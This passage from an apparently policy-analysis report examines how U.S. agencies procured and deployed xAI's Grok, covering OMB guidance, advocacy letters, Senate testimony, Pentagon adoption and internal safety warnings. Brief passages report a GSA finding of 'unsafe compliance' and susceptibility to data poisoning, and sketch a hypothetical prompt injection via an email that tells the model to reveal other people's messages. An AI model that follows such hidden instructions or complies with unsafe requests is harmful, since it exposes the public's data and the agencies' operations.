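M-26-04 therefore meets the coalition's demands only in part. It doesn't mention Grok, so it lacks the ban the groups had asked OMB to include. It does require each agency to judge whether a model complies, which resembles the compliance determination the groups requested in October. But agencies make this judgment separately, largely from the vendor's documents, and don't have to publish it. Hickok objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and drops the independent testing in M-25-22. This objection is fair for older deals such as xAI's, which M-25-22 does not cover, but too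 strong for new contracts, because M-26-04 supplements M-25-22 and leaves its testing rules in force.

### Drafting letters and deciding benefits

Suppose a civilian benefits agency orders Grok through OneGov in May 2026. Its staff use the chatbot to draft routine letters, such as notices of new office hours. Later the agency also wants Grok to read applicants' files and recommend whether they qualify for payments.

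| Duty | Drafting routine letters | Helping decide benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Get vendor documents and include compliance terms (M-26-04) | Yes | Yes, and the agency may ask for more, such as bias test results |
| Authorize the system before deployment | Yes | Yes |
| List the use in the public inventory (M-25-21) | Yes | Yes |
| Test before deployment, assess the impact, monitor results, train staff and offer appeals (M-25-21) | No | Yes, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applies |
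| Stop if the use cannot meet the safeguards (M-25-21) | No | Yes |

The testing rules in M-25-22 would apply to both uses if the agency ran its own solicitation. It is less clear whether they apply to an order under a deal that GSA made before the rules took effect.

OMB lists decisions about benefits eligibility among the uses of AI it presumes to be high-impact, and having an employee sign each decision would not by itself exempt this use. The agency would have to test Grok under realistic conditions, if necessary by asking it questions and checking the answers. Someone in the agency who had not worked on the project would review the impact assessment, and a named official would sign to accept the risk. Applicants would need access to timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. If officials argued that Grok's recommendation was not a principal basis for the decision,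 they would have to explain why in writing and publish a summary.

If testing then showed that Grok treated applicants differently because of their surnames, and nobody could correct it, the agency would have to stop using Grok for benefits. It could still use Grok for the letters. If Grok put an antisemitic remark in a letter, staff could report it and the agency could demand a correction from xAI, or eventually end the contract, but M-25-21 would not require it to stop using Grok.

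### What Kratsios told the Senate

The coalition's other main evidence was the testimony of Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 10 September 2025. In October, the coalition called his testimony an official acknowledgment that Grok's reported outputs violated the order and OMB's guidance. The Senate hearing record supports only part of that claim.

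Kratsios's answer to Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, helps the coalition most. Rosen had described antisemitic tirades by Grok and asked him to commit to keeping such material out of government AI. Kratsios replied that her examples "obviously" were not truth-seeking and accurate, and that the order was meant to help avoid such behavior. When Gary Peters of Michigan asked why the administration had not followed its own standards in acquiring Grok, Kratsios restated the order and did not discuss Grok. The groups also quoted his remark to Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican who had been complaining about ChatGPT, that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".

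The groups got the sequence of the exchange between Kratsios and Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrong. They quoted Kratsios as saying that a model would violate the order if it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate, and presented this as his response to a Grok post that Markey had shown him. According to the U.S. Senate record, Kratsios gave that answer earlier, to a hypothetical question about an unnamed AI system. Markey then read out the post, which said that xAI had tried to train Grok "to appeal to the right", and asked whether this was a violation and whether xAI should lose its eligibility for federal contracts. Kratsios began with "Yes", then said that models failing the standard, as future guidance would define it, would be subject to the restrictions. The coalition left out this answer, which supported its case better than the one it quoted.

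But Kratsios's "Yes" came with a condition, and he never said in his own words that Grok as a product violated the order. Public Citizen wrongly claimed in September that he had said so "multiple times", in a press release that Common Dreams carried as *GSA's Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks*. The letters were more careful, but they listed Holocaust denial among the behaviors he had condemned, even though none of these four senators raised it with him. Even a clear statement from Kratsios would not have settled the matter, because the order leaves purchasing decisions to agency heads.

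### Objections to the standard itself

Some critics of Grok also think the government should not test models for ideological neutrality. On 3 August 2026, the privacy group EPIC joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in commenting on GSA's revised draft terms for contracts involving LLMs. EPIC (2026) credited GSA with dropping a clause that would have required models to serve "all lawful purposes" and with adding protections for government data and privacy. But the draft kept a section on the Unbiased AI Principles, which the four groups asked GSA to delete.

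The groups argued that GSA had not explained how a developer should build or measure "historical accuracy" or "objectivity". Under the draft, the government could use its own benchmarks to decide whether a model complied. If the model did not, the government could end the contract and charge the company for removing it. The groups warned that because the terms were undefined, an administration could use this power to push developers toward its own politics. Markey had made much the same argument to Kratsios, calling the policy extortion, minutes before he asked whether the policy disqualified xAI.

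Hickok is more sympathetic to the aim but doubts that an LLM can meet it, because a model reproduces patterns in its training data and has no mechanism for determining what is true. Even if a model has no such mechanism, testers can count how often it gets settled facts wrong, such as the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Neutrality is much harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer to a political question. M-26-04 suggests comparing a model's answers to paired political prompts, as xAI did for Grok 4, but OMB set no passing score. Kratsios told the U.S. Senate hearing that the ability to evaluate these models was "still not complete".

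EPIC had signed the coalition's first two letters, which relied on the principles EPIC now wanted removed from contracts. The two positions are partly compatible, because an organization can oppose a rule and still insist that the government apply it to Musk's company as strictly as to any other. EPIC had also supported the safeguards for high-impact AI before Trump signed the order, which gave it a separate reason to object to Grok. And some outputs, such as praise for Hitler, fail any reasonable version of the standard, however vague it is in harder cases.

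The letters' wording is harder to reconcile with the later comments. In October the coalition called the order and OMB's guidance "clear and unequivocal", but EPIC and its partners now describe the same principles as poorly defined. The later description is more accurate. Removing the principles would also weaken the campaign against Grok, because they are the main basis for challenging its use in everyday work that isn't high-impact. GSA could hardly delete them on its own anyway, since the executive order requires agencies to put them in new LLM contracts.

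## How the government responded, and what its own testing found

Four weeks after the coalition asked OMB to keep Grok out of government, GSA offered Grok to every federal agency. Under the OneGov agreement announced on 25 September 2025, an agency pays $0.42 for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. The offer lasts 18 months, until March 2027, longer than any earlier AI deal GSA had made under OneGov. xAI also promised training and a team of engineers to help agencies use the models. Agencies that wanted more features, or a version in line with federal and Pentagon cloud security standards, could upgrade to an enterprise subscription.

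### The case for keeping Grok

Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, argued that an efficient and accountable government needs wide access to advanced AI models. He also said the deal would help America win the global AI race. In the same announcement, Musk said xAI had the world's most capable models. On this view, excluding Grok would deprive agencies of a leading product that cost them almost nothing.

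A GSA official told FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*) that the agency's AI safety team had analyzed Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from its data scientists. They tried to reproduce the faults reported in the press, tested for systemic bias and looked for the root cause of the safety problems. The team gave its results to the Office of the Chief Data Officer, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. The official said GSA was still monitoring the models and running safety benchmarks.

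If this account is right, someone in government had examined Grok for the kind of behavior the coalition was complaining about. But FedScoop didn't name the official or report whether the testers reproduced the faults, what they asked, or what counted as a pass. The official also said nothing about Grok 4 Fast, whose model card xAI had dated six days before the deal. GSA approves models by "family", so it may have treated the faster version as covered.

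In February 2026, after reports of dissent inside GSA, Gruenbaum defended the review on the record. He said GSA rigorously evaluates models through "a comprehensive internal review process", had followed established procedures, and stood by its decision to keep Grok on the Schedule. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. xAI said very little. When FedScoop asked about the October letter, the company sent an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

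### OMB's silence

OMB does not seem to have answered any of the three letters. For the August and October letters, the evidence is Public Citizen's own statement that it had received no reply, reported in Decrypt's *Group Asks Federal Agency to Halt Use of Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2025). OMB and GSA also gave no comment for FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*, and OMB did not respond to questions for Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026).

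There is less evidence of how OMB responded to the February letter. In Public Citizen's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), sent that July, Branch wrote that to the group's knowledge OMB had released no compliance determination or completed review of Grok. That makes a substantive reply unlikely, though OMB may still have written back. Agencies don't have to answer open letters, and the lack of a reply would not show whether anyone at OMB looked into the complaint.

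### Warnings from inside the agencies

On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* revealed doubts about Grok within the government. A GSA team that studies AI had written a report on Grok's safety problems and circulated it to top officials. The team concluded that the failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. Unsafe compliance means doing what a user asks when the model should refuse.

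The Journal quoted those words directly from the report, so they are stronger evidence than most of the article. Unnamed sources told the Journal who received the report, and said that GSA had kept Grok off USAi, its platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns. Grok's absence from the platform is better established. FedScoop had noted it in September, and in February the Journal found that the USAi website displayed xAI's logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The unnamed sources said GSA officials had recently been told to add the logo.

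Grok's exclusion is awkward for GSA, which was selling the model to every federal agency while leaving it off a platform built for experiments. One possible explanation is that GSA vouches only for the supplier when it lists a product on the Schedule, while it is responsible for how models behave on its own platform. But the agency had said in September that Grok 4 met its safety team's guidelines, and it is hard to see why a model that met them would be too risky for a test site. Gruenbaum's statement didn't deny that the team had raised concerns.

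The Journal's account of the Pentagon relies even more on unnamed people. Under President Biden, they said, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok because its training data were hard to trace, its guardrails were weak and xAI had done too little red-teaming. Later, the department's responsible AI team, led by Matthew Johnson, circulated memos on Grok's safety issues that questioned whether it was consistent with government ethics and standards. Johnson left about two weeks before the article appeared. The sources said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to expand AI. When asked, Johnson pointed only to a farewell post, which praised the team for delivering in "impossible situations" but did not confirm the reason.

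The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns particular to Grok, according to people familiar with the classified review. They said the finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The review predates Grok 4 by eight months, so it is weak evidence about the model agencies can buy now, and nobody outside government can examine its reasoning.

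People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that recent tests showed it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. This could be a particular problem for Grok because, as Branch told Decrypt, its training data include posts from X, where almost anyone can publish. However, officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games and may stem from the same willingness to comply.

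None of these anonymous accounts would establish on its own that Grok is less safe than its competitors. The GSA team's conclusion is more credible because it agrees with Microsoft's published tests of Grok 4. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* treated the Journal's report as confirmation of the group's own warnings. The Journal's report confirms the safety concern, but the published passage from the GSA report doesn't address truthfulness or political bias, which are the two qualities the executive order covers.

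### Grok on X and Grok in an agency

The same model can behave very differently depending on its setup. A company or agency writes the model's instructions (the system prompt), chooses which tools it can use, such as web search, and may add filters that block certain requests and answers. On X, Grok replies publicly to users under instructions that xAI writes for a social network. An agency gets the model separately and can give it different instructions and filters.

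The coalition's evidence came almost entirely from the public versions of Grok. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts of July 2025 on instructions it then removed, so a defender of Grok can reasonably argue that an agency using different instructions should not expect the same posts. The image scandal on X is even weaker evidence about a tool that summarizes documents. In November 2025, Public Citizen cited a Cornell study of Grokipedia, Musk's AI-powered encyclopedia, which is even further removed from the product agencies buy. According to Decrypt, the study found that Grokipedia repeatedly surfaced extremist websites, including the neo-Nazi site Stormfront.

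The GSA team's warning is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the team was assessing Grok for government use. A fault that appears without safeguards is probably in the model itself. xAI reported a low rate of harmful answers for Grok 4, but it measured that rate with safeguards on, so the two findings are compatible. If both are right, Grok's safety depends heavily on added safeguards.

If an agency connected Grok to a tool that sorts emails from the public without adding filters, a sender could hide instructions in an email telling the model to reveal other people's messages. An overly compliant model would be more likely to follow them. Staff who used a finished chat product instead would have whatever protection xAI had built in. Because the risk depends on the setup, neither the GSA warning nor GSA's approval in September is enough to tell whether a particular agency's use of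 Grok is safe.

Other companies' models have similar weaknesses. By November 2026, FedScoop had reported that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced viable terror plans in a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The result supports the objection that the coalition held Grok to a standard its competitors might not meet either, though it doesn't show that the four models are equally unsafe.

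### What became of each demand

| Demand | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Grok from all federal use | August 2025 | Refused in practice: GSA signed the OneGov deal four weeks later |
| Suspend the OneGov offer | October 2025, February 2026 | Not met: Reuters described the offer as still open in May 2026 |
| Complete a compliance determination | October, February | No published determination; a GSA official described an internal review |
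| Say whether anyone tested Grok against the executive order | October, February | Partly met: the GSA official mentioned tests for bias, but not the order |
| Release safety tests, red-teaming results and risk assessments | October, February | No official release known; The Wall Street Journal published a passage from one report |
| Explain to Congress and the public how the deal fits the rules | October | No explanation from OMB known |
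| Investigate how Grok got through procurement, and state the legal basis for keeping it | February | No OMB investigation or legal explanation known |

The October letter did not contribute to the partial success on testing, because FedScoop had published the official's account a month earlier. The August letter might have encouraged GSA to talk about its tests, but Democrats in Congress had been asking similar questions since July.

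Edward Forst, Trump's nominee to run GSA, came closest to offering an inquiry. At his confirmation hearing the week before the October letter, he told senators that he had not been privy to the decision on Grok but was open to looking into the process. He was running GSA by September 2026. In the meantime, the agency's public position was Gruenbaum's statement that it had followed its procedures.

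OMB's December 2025 guidance partly met the coalition's demands, but Trump had ordered the guidance before the campaign began, so it is not evidence that the letters worked.

### The Pentagon goes further

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform for unclassified work. In February, soon after the image scandal, xAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on Grok's use in classified systems. By May, xAI was one of seven companies deploying AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Reuters.

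Grok and ChatGPT both became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) calls the supplier Starshield AI, not xAI, in *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use the platform. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) lists supply chain management and market research for purchasing staff among Grok's intended uses.

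Both chatbots hold Impact Level 5 accreditation, the highest the Pentagon gives for sensitive but unclassified data. The accreditation concerns whether a cloud system can store and process such data securely, so it is relevant to fears of a leak but not to whether Grok's answers are accurate or unbiased.

A dispute with Anthropic gave the Pentagon a strong reason to want Grok, unrelated to the coalition's complaints. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. xAI agreed to this. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August 2026 a federal judge ruled the department's actions illegal. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the Journal in February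 that he did not consider Grok and Claude equal in performance across the capabilities the military needs. The Pentagon may have been willing to accept a weaker model for fewer restrictions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had already questioned xAI's $200 million contract in September 2025, according to her office's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026). On 15 March 2026, she sent Hegseth ten questions about classified access (Warren, 2026). She requested the agreement and the department's communications with Musk and xAI, and asked what would stop Grok from leaking secrets or contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. In two questions close to the coalition's, she asked whether the department had made xAI fix the problems that GSA and the NSA had found, and whether it had put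 Grok through the testing usual for defense purchases.

Much of Warren's evidence about the agencies' warnings came from the Journal, so the letter does not independently confirm them. But Warren sits on the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon, so she was better placed than an outside group to demand test records. She set a deadline of 30 March for answers. The Pentagon went ahead with Grok, whatever its answers to her.

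### Little use in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies, meanwhile, seem to have had little interest in Grok. Reuters examined the government's AI inventory for 2025 and found more than 400 uses of AI that named a vendor. Three involved Grok or xAI:

| Supplier or technology | Uses naming it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, including through Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
| Gemini and other Alphabet products | 33 |
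| Anthropic's Claude | 26 |
| Grok or xAI | 3 |

The three were limited tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. Reuters also found staff at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Department of Health and Human Services using Grok for simple tasks such as writing first drafts and social media posts. Reuters appears to have counted these uses separately.

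These numbers are rough. Agencies often left the vendor's name blank and disagreed on what counted as a use, and the inventory omits the Pentagon and most national security work. OpenAI's total also includes Copilot, which runs on its models, so it is too high for comparing chatbots. Grok joined OneGov only in late September 2025, so it had little time to appear in that year's records. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals were less than two months older, so timing probably explains only part of the gap.

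There is little evidence that the coalition's letters caused Grok's limited use in federal agencies. None of the people Reuters quoted mentioned them. A Pentagon source said engineers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, generally passed over Grok because it was "just not the best model out there". A person familiar with a failed xAI bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs said the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. xAI had only recently begun seeking FedRAMP High authorization, a security approval for sensitive government work, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. Three of that department's technology staff didn't know of anyone there using Grok.

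Private companies avoided Grok too, although the coalition had never written to them. Netskope, which monitors web traffic for thousands of corporate customers, told Reuters that the share of those customers' users who used Grok had fallen from a peak of 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The letters may have made some officials more wary by keeping Grok's record in the news, but quality, security approvals and competition are better explanations for its low use.

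Grok was still available in at least one agency in September 2026, when OPM employees could choose among ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). More than 70% of the staff used at least one language model, but that figure doesn't show how many chose Grok, and an OPM spokesperson had told Reuters in May that Copilot was the most commonly used. Later that month, Musk shared a post saying that Grok was "helping power" America.gov, a new government AI website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) went further and described Grok as the engine behind the site, but cited only the post. Without government confirmation, this is weak evidence that Grok has a larger role.

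### The records requests and the March 2027 deadline

After the letters went unanswered, Public Citizen announced requests to OMB and GSA in July 2026 for records under the Freedom of Information Act. It described the requests as the start of its own investigation. It wanted to know whether the government had followed its own standards before giving agencies access to Grok, and whether officials had disregarded internal concerns.

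Branch's 14 July request to OMB asked for final compliance determinations and completed reviews of Grok since January 2023, and for records of any OMB role in approving it. It also covers OMB's communications with xAI, and messages conveying OMB's final decisions to GSA, the Pentagon and other agencies. Branch probably limited most of the request to "final" records because agencies can often withhold drafts and internal deliberations. But a staff warning that nobody acted on might not count as final.

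GSA is more likely to have relevant records, since it did the testing. OMB may have no determination to release, because its rules leave that judgment to individual agencies. Even a reply saying so would help Public Citizen by showing that OMB, which the coalition had written to three times, had never assessed Grok itself.

Branch asked OMB to respond within the legal limit of 20 working days, or by about 11 August. By early December 2026, neither a release of records nor a lawsuit over the requests seemed to have become public.

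GSA must soon decide what to do about xAI's OneGov deal, which expires in March 2027. It has handled similar deals in different ways. In October, GSA and OpenAI replaced the company's $1 offer with half-price, usage-based terms that last until the end of 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). GSA has instead extended Google's nearly free offer twice for short periods, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA says it is renewing agreements "where appropriate" but hasn't explained when that is. If it extends xAI's deal, it is supposed to add the compliance terms from OMB's December 2025 guidance where practicable.
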